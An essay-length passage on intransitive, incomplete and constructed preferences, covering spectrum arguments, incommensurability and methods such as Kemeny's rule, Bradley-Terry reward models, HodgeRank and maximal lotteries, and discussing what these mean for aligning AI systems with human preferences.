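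Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that people cannot keep both answers and transitivity, and that giving up any of the three has very serious drawbacks. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls in the air, who keeps rescuing whichever one is falling. Some utilitarians give up the second answer and accept that enough mosquito bites would be worse than torture. By the same reasoning, they would have to let an innocent person suffer agony for years if enough other people each got one lick of a lollipop.

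The audiences' answers are weaker evidence than their near-unanimity suggests. Twenty doublings turn two years into about two million, and nobody has experience comparing lives that long. Temkin replies that similar arguments work with many people living at the same time. That version avoids the impossible lifespans, but it concerns how to weigh some people's pain against others', rather than what one person wants for themselves.

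The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a shorter chain, which fits into a normal lifetime. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. At the start of each week he can try out any settings before the dial returns to where it was. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he seems to have a good reason to advance every time. At the top he would have $10 million and be in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, since they like to eat but also care how they look.

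Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, object that Quinn's description is contradictory. If every setting felt exactly like the one below it, setting 1,000 would be as painless as setting 0. Some neighbouring settings must therefore feel different. The man could find out which by recording his pain many times at each setting. He might report slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. He would then know how much more pain to expect if he took the next $10,000.

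Comparing adjacent settings only with each other could hide such differences. Suppose he reports "very great pain" 49% of the time when he jumps from 0 to 750, and 51% of the time when he jumps from 0 to 751. If he moves back and forth between 750 and 751, he might report it exactly half the time at each.

The puzzle can survive this objection if each step hurts slightly and the money always seems worth it. But if pain and money simply add up, a thousand good bargains cannot make a bad one. Voorhoeve and Binmore think that the man is using a shortcut, in which people ignore any respect in which two options are similar and decide on the rest. They illustrate it with three job applicants:

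| | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant X | 2 | 6 |
| Applicant Y | 3 | 4 |
| Applicant Z | 4 | 2 |

An employer treats scores that differ by one point as similar. X and Y are similar in intelligence, so the employer picks X, who has more experience. For the same reason, the employer picks Y over Z. X and Z differ clearly in both respects, so the employer goes by intelligence, which matters more, and picks Z. The employer ignored two small differences in intelligence that together are large enough to decide the choice between X and Z.

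Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people would revise their choices once they saw what the shortcut had led to. The shortcut could also explain the answers to Temkin's first question, where the pains are similar in intensity but very different in length. Temkin would deny that his audiences ignore the difference in intensity. He thinks they weigh it against the difference in duration and correctly judge that the difference in duration matters more.

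### Vagueness along the chain

Another way to avoid the cycle is to deny that all the steps in the chain hold. This is hard to believe at first, because no single step looks wrong. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, compares the problem with a line of 1,000 people, the first 2.5 metres tall and each of the others a millimetre shorter than the one before. A millimetre never seems to make the difference between being tall and not being tall, yet the last person, at about 1.5 metres, is not tall. "Tall" is a vague word, with no definite point at which it stops applying, but nobody concludes from this that there are no tall people.

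Thomas shows that vagueness can produce a spectrum argument too. One pleasure can be said to "outdo" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. This relation is transitive by definition. In a series of pleasures that starts with an ecstatic one, where each is slightly less intense than the last and lasts twice as long, each seems to outdo the one before. But the final pleasure is barely noticeable and never ecstatic, so it cannot outdo the first. Some pleasure must therefore fail to outdo the one before it. This happens where the pleasures stop being ecstatic, and it is vague where that is. In Temkin's example, it may likewise be vague where a pain stops being the kind that ruins a life.

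Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that this blocks the argument. They also accept a similar reply, that some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. But they think both replies are harder to accept than their supporters have noticed. If, at every step, making the milder pain last long enough would definitely make it worse, we could choose long enough durations to rebuild the whole chain. Both replies therefore require a step at which no duration is long enough. The milder pain at that step would be almost as intense as the other, but would not be definitely worse even if it lasted a million times as long. Handfield and Rabinowicz call this radical incommensurability, or radical indeterminacy if the cause is vagueness.

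Someone who accepts either reply no longer has a cycle, but for at least one pair of lives they cannot say which they prefer, even though they know everything about both.

### Options that a person cannot rank

The usual argument that such gaps exist concerns much more ordinary choices. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and who prefers neither to the other. If the legal career became slightly better, say by paying $1,000 more a year, they would prefer it to the original legal career but still have no preference between law and music. Had they been indifferent between law and music, the raise would have made them prefer law, because anything better than one of two equal options is better than the other. So they were not indifferent.

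The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to the 1950s, including a hint by Savage in 1954. The argument gives a practical way to tell gaps from ties, because adding a small bonus to one option breaks a tie but doesn't close a gap.

Forced choices can make a gap look like a cycle. The person strictly prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, and has no other strict preference among the three options. If they toss a coin whenever they have no preference, then one time in four they will choose the original legal career over music and music over the better-paid legal career. Together with their real preference for more pay, these choices form a cycle. Anyone who "corrected" it would be removing a conflict the person never had, and might record a firm preference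 for one career where the person had none.

The small-improvement argument assumes that indifference is transitive. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* shows that we can reverse the argument by assuming instead that preferences are complete, so that anyone who prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them. The person is then indifferent between law and music, and between music and better-paid law, yet prefers better-paid law to law, so transitivity fails instead of completeness. Raleigh concludes that the argument cannot establish gaps for someone who has no independent reason to keep transitivity. Both readings pose much the same problem for optimisation, because music would need the same score as both legal careers, and one of those has to score higher than the other.

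The simplest reply is that the person does not know enough, and that with full knowledge of both lives they might rank the two careers easily. This is surely true of some difficult choices, but it is less convincing where a person knows the options well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. A migrant who had lived in both might still be unable to say which is better.

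Broome replies that these are cases of vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not help. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music for a person, worse or equally good, although one of the three must hold. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome compares such cases with two colours that do not seem equally red, though neither seems redder than the other. He admits that neither of his two general arguments for this view is conclusive. The view's main advantage is that it needs no special kind of relation between values, since everyone already accepts that ordinary comparative words can be vague.

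Chang thinks there is such a relation. In her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity. Neither is more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but we can still compare them. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so we can compare those two. She argues that a small change in a single respect could not make a comparison impossible. If so, we can compare every sculptor in the series with Mozart, including Michelangelo. People who appeal to vagueness would reject this assumption about small changes.

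More information can fill a gap that comes from ignorance, but anyone who fills a gap that comes from vagueness is choosing for the person. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz leaves that choice to the person by defining two options as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Two people could then form opposite preferences between music and law without either making a mistake.

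### Preferences that people construct when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. They then put one together using whatever the question brings to mind. The best-known evidence comes from his work with Sarah Lichtenstein on bets such as these:

- The first bet pays $4 with a chance of 35 in 36, and otherwise loses $1.
- The second bet pays $16 with a chance of 11 in 36, and otherwise loses $1.50.

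The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. People often choose to play the first, which they will almost certainly win. But when asked to price each bet, many of the same people name a higher price for the second. This pattern is called a preference reversal.

A reversal implies a cycle if the prices show how much the person values each bet. If someone chooses the first bet but prices it at $3.50 and the second at $5, they should prefer the second bet to $4 in cash, and $4 in cash to the first bet, even though they chose the first bet over the second. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1983 that these preferences are real and that regret theory can explain them. Slovic and Lichtenstein argued in the same year that people instead use different mental processes to choose and to set a price. Setting a price in dollars draws attention to the $16. If they are right, the two tasks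 do not reveal a single set of preferences, cyclic or otherwise.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes similar effects that researchers have found in many other settings. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. The wording and order of survey questions change the answers. Choosing can also change a preference, since people often come to value the option they chose more highly and the one they rejected less, especially if they were unsure to begin with. Asking people about their preferences can therefore affect those preferences.

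Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are therefore the wrong target for AI systems. In their account, people first judge options by separate values, such as helpfulness or beauty, then weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can, and then decide. A preference is only the result of this process, and may be incomplete if the person cannot weigh one value against another. A record that someone preferred x to y leaves out the reasons, so it is little help in predicting what they would want in a new situation. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure.

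Edelman and colleagues also criticise attempts to solve this problem by correcting preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice unreliable, and cannot derive the answer from the preferences themselves. Harsanyi openly made one such judgement when he excluded malicious preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on what that is. The proposal still allows training on preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. It also still depends on asking people what they want, since those who negotiate the standards have to say what they think a good assistant would do, and the wording of a question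 can influence that answer too. If they value both honesty and kindness, they may find these as hard to weigh against each other as law and music.

The best defence of using preferences is that people can construct a preference and still hold it firmly. Someone who has never thought about where to live may have no preference between two flats until she has visited both and thought about the commute, the light and the rent. If she would reach the same conclusion next month, and approves of how she reached it, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask of a preference. Kanwal and Tran accept that people construct their preferences, but still want AI systems to help keep those preferences coherent and endorsed on reflection. They also cite research showing that broad values such as security and benevolence persist over time and appear across cultures.

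However, broad values do not settle particular choices. Someone who has valued security all their life may still choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. A stable preference would have to be the same whether the person chose or set a price, and from one month to the next. If they saw both answers, they might decide that either the price or the choice was a mistake, or find that they have no view about which bet is better.

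## Repairing the choices into a single ranking

Someone who has to act on inconsistent choices often cannot ask people to reconsider them. For example, the annotators who compared a chatbot's responses may have moved on to other work, leaving only a record of their choices. Several methods turn such a record into a ranking, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle, so each method has to set part of the record aside.

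Suppose a hundred people compare three options:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 70 | 30 | 0.40 |
| B or C | 65 | 35 | 0.30 |
| C or A | 55 | 45 | 0.10 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a majority cycle. Each of the hundred people may still be coherent. For example, these percentages would result if 35 people ranked the options ABC, 30 ranked them BCA, 25 ranked them CAB and 10 ranked them ACB. The same percentages could also come from one person who wavers when answering each question a hundred times.

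### Keeping only uncontested preferences

The most cautious repair keeps a preference only if no third option conflicts with it. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, gives a precise version. It starts from a complete preference relation that may contain cycles, such as the majority's verdict on each pair. Option x then ranks at least as high as y in the transitive core if two conditions hold for every option z:

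- If z is at least as good as x, then z is also at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is also at least as good as z.

To test A against B, let z be C. The majority prefers C to A, so the first condition requires C to be at least as good as B. But the majority prefers B to C. The transitive core therefore does not rank A above B, even though 70% of people do. The other two preferences fail in the same way, so the core does not rank any of the three options above another.

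If we add an option D that loses to each of the other three, every option at least as good as A also beats D, and D beats nothing. Both conditions hold, so A ranks above D, and the same is true of B and C. The core rules out D but doesn't determine which of the other three the group should choose.

Nishimura considers rules that always give a transitive result, and proves that the transitive core is the only one that meets six requirements. Two of these explain why it ranks nothing within a cycle where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. First, the rule must never rank x at least as high as y if the data contain only a strict preference for y, so it can only keep or drop each preference in the cycle. Second, it must ignore the options' names. Renaming the options can turn any of the three preferences into any other, so the rule must keep all three or none. Keeping all three would leave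 the cycle in place, so it keeps none. The core ignores the size of each majority, so it would give the same answer if 99% preferred A to B.

The core can keep more of a person's preferences when the cycle is longer. Suppose someone choosing among five numbered options prefers higher numbers to lower ones, except that they prefer option 1 to option 5. Every one of their preferences belongs to some cycle, but the core still ranks 4 above 3 and 3 above 2. It drops only the comparisons that involve 1 or 5. Nishimura suggests that the preference for 1 over 5 may be a mistake, which is plausible if the person was tired or distracted. It is much less plausible for Quinn's self-torturer, who is surest of his preference for setting 0 over setting 1,000. If that were his only preference that ran against the others, the core would rank setting 999 above setting 1.

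The rule does best when the inconsistency comes from coarse perception. Take someone who likes sweet coffee but cannot taste a difference of a gram of sugar or less. They are indifferent between 10 grams and 10.5. They can tell that 11.2 grams is sweeter than 10, but not that it is sweeter than 10.5. Because of this third cup, the core ranks 10.5 grams above 10, and with enough different cups it recovers the whole order by sweetness.

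The same inference goes wrong when a person has gaps in their preferences. In Raz's example, someone prefers a better-paid legal career to the original one but has no preference between either of them and a career in music. Nishimura's method requires a complete relation, so it must treat "no preference" as a tie. The core then ranks better-paid law first, music second and the original legal career third, although the person never preferred music to the original legal career. Nishimura acknowledges that completeness is essential. If the data may contain gaps, no rule meets all six requirements.

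### Unambiguous choice and unanimity

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use choices from larger menus as well as from pairs. They say a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never pick y when x is available. If the only choices observed are from pairs, someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has made three unambiguous choices, which form a cycle. But if the same person also picks A from a menu of all three, they have picked A when C was available and C when A was available, so they don't unambiguously choose either over the other. The remaining unambiguous choices, A over B and B over C, don't form a cycle.

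If the data cover every possible menu, unambiguous choices can never form a cycle. If they did, we could offer the person a menu of exactly the options in the cycle. Whatever they picked, the menu would also contain an option they unambiguously choose over it, so they could not have picked it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, of all relations that never rank an available option above the one chosen, theirs makes the finest distinctions.

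However, the method depends heavily on choices from the larger menus. In the example, whichever option the person picks from the full menu is ranked first, so the method identifies the best option only because the person has already picked it. This is feasible for a shopper choosing among three boxes of ornaments, but nobody can look through all the possible responses to a prompt and pick the best.

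Some conflicts also remain. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who chooses strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best, since the shopper chose it from the full range, or strawberry may be best and the thirty jars overwhelmed the shopper. Choices alone do not settle this, so the method leaves both as candidates.

Under certain conditions, unambiguous choice is the same as unanimity among several utility functions. Suppose a person always maximises some utility function, but which one depends on the circumstances, such as a number someone has just mentioned. If the data include every menu in every circumstance, the person unambiguously chooses x over y exactly when x scores higher than y on every function. The functions could also represent different people or different values held by one person.

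Nishimura derives a similar result for committees. Suppose a committee counts one plan as at least as good as another whenever some member expects it to do at least as well. The committee's preferences can then be intransitive, because different members may support different comparisons. The transitive core of these preferences contains only the comparisons on which all the members agree.

Requiring unanimity among the hundred people in the example is a much stricter standard than using the core of their majority verdicts. At least 30 people dissent on every pair among A, B and C, so none of the three can be ranked against another. If even one person preferred D to A, those two would be unranked as well.

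An agent that has to act on a ranking with gaps needs a further rule. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe two. The first discards an option only if another beats it on every utility function. The second keeps only the options that are best on at least one function. Their example is an AI assistant handling refund requests, which can refund at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. Suppose these options score 10, 0 and 6 for customer satisfaction, and 0, 10 and 6 for preventing fraud. The first rule keeps all three. The second discards the inspection because it is best on neither measure, although many shops would consider it the sensible compromise.

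The assistant can also leave the decision to a person. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, an assistant proposes a change and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either allows the change or switches the assistant off. Deferring is always optimal in this model if the person judges without error and the assistant is uncertain what they want, and never optimal if the person makes errors and the assistant is certain what they want.

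Gaps in a person's preferences complicate this result. A person who must choose between two options they cannot rank may choose differently the next time. An assistant that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as an error and have less reason to defer, although the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the assistant's model of the person must allow for incomplete preferences. Even then, deferring helps only when the person knows something the assistant does not, and someone who has no preference between law and music can give only an arbitrary answer.

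### Overruling as few choices as possible

If a decision cannot wait, the alternative is to produce a complete ranking and accept that it will contradict some of the choices. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest. The hundred people in the example made 300 judgements in all, and there are six possible rankings:

| Ranking | Judgements it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 + 35 + 55 = 120 |
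| C, A, B | 45 + 30 + 65 = 140 |
| B, C, A | 35 + 45 + 70 = 150 |
| A, C, B | 55 + 65 + 30 = 150 |
| B, A, C | 70 + 55 + 35 = 160 |
| C, B, A | 65 + 70 + 45 = 180 |

The rule selects the ranking A, B, C, which agrees with the majorities for A over B and for B over C but overrules the 55 people who prefer C to A. In any cycle of three, Kemeny's rule overrules the smallest majority, so a small change in preferences can alter the ranking when two majorities are similar in size. If only 54 people preferred B to C, the rule would overrule them instead, and C would move from last place to first.

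Checking every ranking is easy with three options, but ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, note that finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large numbers of options.

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend the same idea to one person's choices from menus of any size. For each possible ranking, they count how many options on each menu rank above the one the person picked. Picking the second-best of ten options counts as 1, and picking the worst counts as 9. The ranking with the lowest average count is their estimate of the person's preferences, and that average is the swaps index. When every menu is a pair, each contradiction counts as 1, so the method selects the same ranking as Kemeny's rule. In the example, the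 index is 120/300, or 0.4, compared with about 0.5 if every answer were decided by a coin toss.

The swaps index weights each choice by how often people make it, so it can disagree with the more cautious methods. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, a person makes 100 choices, picking x over y 48 times, y over z 48 times, z over x twice, and y from a menu of all three twice. The swaps method ranks x first, y second and z third, treating the four rare choices as errors. But this person never picked x when z was available, so by Bernheim and Rangel's definition they unambiguously choose z over x. The transitive core ranks y above x. The swaps ranking is clearly the most sensible of the three if the rare choices were slips, but it is wrong if the person seldom faced the choice between x and z and was sure of the answer when they did.

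Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ranking if, for every two options, the person picks the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. This condition holds in many common models of error, including ones in which people occasionally pick at random. It can fail when people overlook good options.

However, the condition cannot hold for the three-option example, whether the choices come from one person or many. It requires a ranking in which the higher option wins every pair, and no such ranking exists when the winners form a cycle. The theorem therefore supports the method when the inconsistencies are noise around a coherent preference. When the cycle is in the percentages themselves, A, B, C is still the closest ranking to the choices, but there may be no true ranking to recover. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend caution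 when the index is high, for instance by drawing conclusions only about options on which the choices conflict less.

Neither method provides evidence that the 55 people who prefer C to A are mistaken. They lose because their majority is the smallest. If the group reconsidered, it might well give up its preference for B over C instead.

### Fitting one score

The usual way of training a reward model also produces a complete ranking, and it corresponds to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An option's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. In the example, 70% prefer A to B and 45% prefer A to C, so A's Borda score is 0.575. B's is the average of 0.30 and 0.65, or 0.475, and C's is the average of 0.35 and 0.55, or 0.45.

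Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model ranks options in exactly this order if it can give every option its own score and has complete data on every pair. The proof is short. Write r(x) for the score of option x and p(x, y) for the share who prefer x to y. If x leads y by d = r(x) − r(y), the model predicts that a share σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) will prefer x. The average penalty on this pair is

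−p(x, y) log σ(d) − (1 − p(x, y)) log σ(−d)

If d increases slightly, the penalty changes at the rate σ(d) − p(x, y), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Raising r(x) increases x's lead over every rival by the same amount. At the best fit, a small change in r(x) must make no difference to the total penalty, so these rates must add up to zero across all of x's rivals:

sum over rivals y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over rivals y of p(x, y)

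Dividing both sides by the number of rivals gives x's average predicted share on the left and its Borda score on the right. The model therefore predicts each option's average share correctly, though it may mispredict every pair.

Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if x had also tied against itself, shows that the two orders match. The left side becomes F(r(x)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the options z. F is the same function for every option and increases with t, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher r, and vice versa. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the averages to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that several later authors, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it.

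With C's score set at 0, the best fit in the example gives A about 0.34 and B about 0.07. The model then makes these predictions:

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 57% |
| B over C | 65% | 52% |
| A over C | 45% | 58% |

A's average is 57.5% in both columns, but the model predicts that most people prefer A to C when most prefer C to A.

Borda scores and Kemeny's rule agree in this example, but they can disagree. If 54% instead of 65% preferred B to C, Kemeny's rule would put C first, while A would keep the highest Borda score. They can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 people rank three options X, Y, Z and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Majorities prefer X to both Y and Z, so Kemeny's rule puts X first. But Y has a Borda score of 0.7 and X only 0.6, because everybody prefers Y to Z while 40 people rank X last. A reward model could represent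 the majority ranking, which has no cycle, but the standard way of fitting the model would put Y first. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring options that are broadly acceptable. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, and Y may be the better choice for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

Borda scores also depend on which other options are in the data. If the original example included two more options that people judged exactly as they judge C, B's score would rise to 0.5625 and A's would fall to 0.5125. B would then rank first, although nobody had changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's independence condition rules this out.

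Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. They are trained on a small sample of the possible pairs, and adjusting the score of one response also affects the scores of similar ones. Some developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks options by the number of majorities they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. A, B and C each win one, so all three tie, and the difference between 70% and 55% is lost.

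### Measuring the misfit

A Bradley-Terry model gives A the top score, but the score doesn't show that most people prefer C to A. Jiang and colleagues argue that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability". Their method, now usually called HodgeRank, provides one by splitting the margins into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part.

The method looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to the margins, measured by the sum of squared errors. When people have compared every pair equally often, the best score for an option is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. A is 0.4 ahead of B and 0.1 behind C, so its score is 0.3/3, or 0.1. B's score is −0.033 and C's is −0.067. This is again the Borda order, and HodgeRank extends it to data with missing comparisons. Subtracting the differences between scores from the margins leaves the circular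 part:

| Pair | Margin | Explained by scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| B over C | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |
| Sum of squares | 0.260 | 0.047 | 0.213 |

The circular part is an equal margin for A over B, B over C and C over A. The squares of the two parts, summed over the three pairs, equal the sum of the squared margins, so we can divide that total between them. Scores explain about 18% of it (0.047/0.26), and the circular part explains the other 82%.

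With more options, the method can also show where the inconsistency lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The circular part then consists of small loops among similar foods, so the ranking is reliable between the two groups but not within them. Other data may have one large loop and no small ones. If people compare each of six options only with its neighbours in a ring, and prefer each to the next, all six form a cycle but no three do.

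Jiang and colleagues think the circular part may be an inherent feature of what a group or a person prefers rather than mere error, so some newer models keep it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a preference model for training language models that adds a circular term to the ordinary scores, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) applies the same split to records of wins and losses. Such models can represent a majority cycle, but they no longer reduce each option to one number, so someone still has to decide what to maximise. One could use the scores and ignore the circular term, or choose by a method that needs no ranking, such as a maximal lottery.

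### Whether a percentage can define "coherent enough"

Jiang and colleagues say only that a small circular part supports the ranking and a large one undermines it. Although it would be convenient, there are good reasons not to set a threshold, such as counting preferences as coherent enough to optimise if no more than 20% of the squared margins is circular.

Majority margins can have a circular part without forming a cycle. In the example with X, Y and Z, every person is coherent and the majorities form a ranking, but 31% of the squared margins is circular. Scores can fit the margins exactly only if the margin between X and Z equals the margin between X and Y plus the margin between Y and Z, which is a much stronger requirement than transitivity. With three options, a majority cycle is impossible if the circular share is below one third, guaranteed if it is above two thirds, and possible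 in between.

The circular share also depends on which options are compared. If we add an option D to the original example, and 90% of people prefer each of A, B and C to it, the circular share drops from 82% to 10% because the scores fit the large margins against D well. The preferences among A, B and C are still just as circular. A developer could therefore get the circular share below almost any threshold by including enough bad responses.

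The choice of scale matters too, though usually less. HodgeRank can use log odds instead of margins, which changes the circular share in the example from 82% to 81%. The difference is larger for very uneven preferences. If a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, with x leading y by 3 points and y leading z by 3, the circular share is zero in log odds but about 8% in margins.

Random variation in small samples also creates a circular part, even where there is none in the population. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that the certificate of reliability came without a formal procedure for using it, and develop statistical tests of whether the circular part is larger than chance would produce. In the example, the three margins around the loop add up to 0.8, but they would add up to zero if scores fitted exactly. If a separate group of ten people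 had judged each pair, the standard error of this sum would be about 0.52, so 0.8 could easily be chance. With a hundred people per pair, it would be about 0.17, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Even then, the test would not show a majority cycle. A result of 55 to 45 among a hundred people is about one standard error from an even split, so most of the population might prefer A to C. The researchers could be confident that no set of scores fits the margins and still not know whether the majorities form a ranking.

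Missing comparisons can hide circular preferences altogether. If people compare only A with B and B with C, scores fit both margins perfectly and the circular part is zero. Singh and Davidov prove that their tests detect nothing when the compared pairs form no loops. Annotators of language models see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of responses, so a low circular share may just mean that few people answered the questions that would have revealed a cycle.

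The threshold's main weakness is that it averages over all the options, while a decision usually concerns a few of them. Someone who has to pick one option is better served by knowing how many people would prefer a particular alternative. If the group gets A, 55 people would prefer C. If it gets C, 65 would prefer B, and if it gets B, 70 would prefer A. Adding D doesn't change these numbers. The record strongly supports rejecting D, but it gives little basis for telling the 55 people who prefer C that the group wants A.

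## Choosing without a ranking

A random choice among the options in a cycle need not lose to anything, even though each option loses to another. Suppose the shopper with the ornament boxes has three equally strong preferences and decides to roll a die that gives each box an equal chance. Before she rolls, someone offers her box 1 instead. If the die would have picked box 1, the offer makes no difference. If it would have picked box 2, she gains by accepting, and if it would have picked box 3, she loses by the same amount. She therefore has no reason to accept, and the same is true if she is offered box 2 or box 3.

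Several methods build on this idea. They keep every pairwise comparison, including those that form a cycle, and look for the best mixture of options instead of the best option.

### A utility function for pairs

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn worked out a theory of this kind for one person in 1982. He replaced the utility of a single option, u(x), with a function of two options, f(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x and negative if they prefer y. The function must be skew-symmetric, which means that

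f(x, y) = −f(y, x)

Unlike an ordinary utility function, this one can represent a cycle, because f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) are separate numbers that can all be positive.

To compare two gambles p and q, we average f over every pair of prizes they might produce:

f(p, q) = sum over x and y of p(x) × q(y) × f(x, y)

This makes f linear in both p and q, which is why Fishburn's theory is called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Like regret theory, it has expected utility as a special case. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) notes that Fishburn's theory and regret theory coincide when the gambles' results are independent of each other.

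A best mixture always exists because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies to games in which two players each secretly name an option, x and y, and the second pays the first f(x, y). Rock-paper-scissors is one such game. Any fixed choice can lose, but a player who picks at random with the right probabilities can guarantee a certain average payment. The theorem states that the highest average payment the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second can limit it. Since f is skew-symmetric, both players are in the same position, so this amount must be zero. Some mixture p therefore has f(p, q) of at least zero against every q, so the person prefers no other mixture to p.

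Brandl and Brandt show that intransitive preferences need not make choice impossible or erratic if mixtures are available, which undercuts a common argument for transitivity. Someone who always picks a best mixture meets two standard tests of consistency. A mixture they choose from a set is also among their choices from any subset that contains it, and a mixture they choose from each of two sets is also among their choices from the combined set.

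However, the theory only compares mixtures before anyone knows the result. Once the shopper has rolled the die and got box 1, she would rather have box 3, just as she would if she had never rolled.

### Maximal lotteries

A group's margins are skew-symmetric too, because A's margin over B is the negative of B's margin over A. The mathematician Germain Kreweras applied the minimax theorem to voting in 1965, and Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. A maximal lottery is a random choice whose average margin is at least zero against every option, and therefore against every mixture of options.

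In the three-option example, the margins are 0.40 for A over B, 0.30 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. The lottery must meet three conditions:

- A must not beat it. The lottery loses to A by 0.40 when it produces B and wins by 0.10 when it produces C, so C must be at least four times as likely as B.
- B must not beat it. The lottery wins by 0.40 with A and loses by 0.30 with C, so A must be at least three quarters as likely as C.
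- C must not beat it. The lottery wins by 0.30 with B and loses by 0.10 with A, so B must be at least a third as likely as A.

Only one set of probabilities meets all three: 37.5% for A, 12.5% for B and 50% for C. The table shows the share of people who prefer the lottery's result to each rival, counting it as an even split when the lottery picks that rival.

| Rival | Lottery gives A (37.5%) | Lottery gives B (12.5%) | Lottery gives C (50%) | Average |
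|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 65% | 50% | 50% |

C is the most likely result even though it has the lowest Borda score. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A's large majority over B raises C's probability. Kreweras's original version counted only which option won each pair, so it would give each option a probability of one third.

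If one option would win a majority vote against each of the others, the maximal lottery picks that option with certainty. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, it picks X, whereas the Borda count picks Y.

### Two conditions that single out the rule

There are many other ways to choose at random. Under random dictatorship, for instance, someone draws one voter's name and the group gets that voter's favourite. With the rankings suggested earlier for the hundred people (35 ABC, 30 BCA, 25 CAB and 10 ACB), A has a 45% chance, B 30% and C 25%.

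In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) argue for maximal lotteries from two conditions. Under the first, population-consistency, if two offices vote separately on where to hold a party and arrive at the same lottery, they should also get that lottery when they vote together.

The second, composition-consistency, concerns variants of an option. Suppose C comes in two versions, and each voter ranks the two next to each other. Adding the second version should not change the chances of A and B, and the two versions should share C's chance in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. Under the maximal lottery in the example, the version that most voters prefer gets all of C's 50%.

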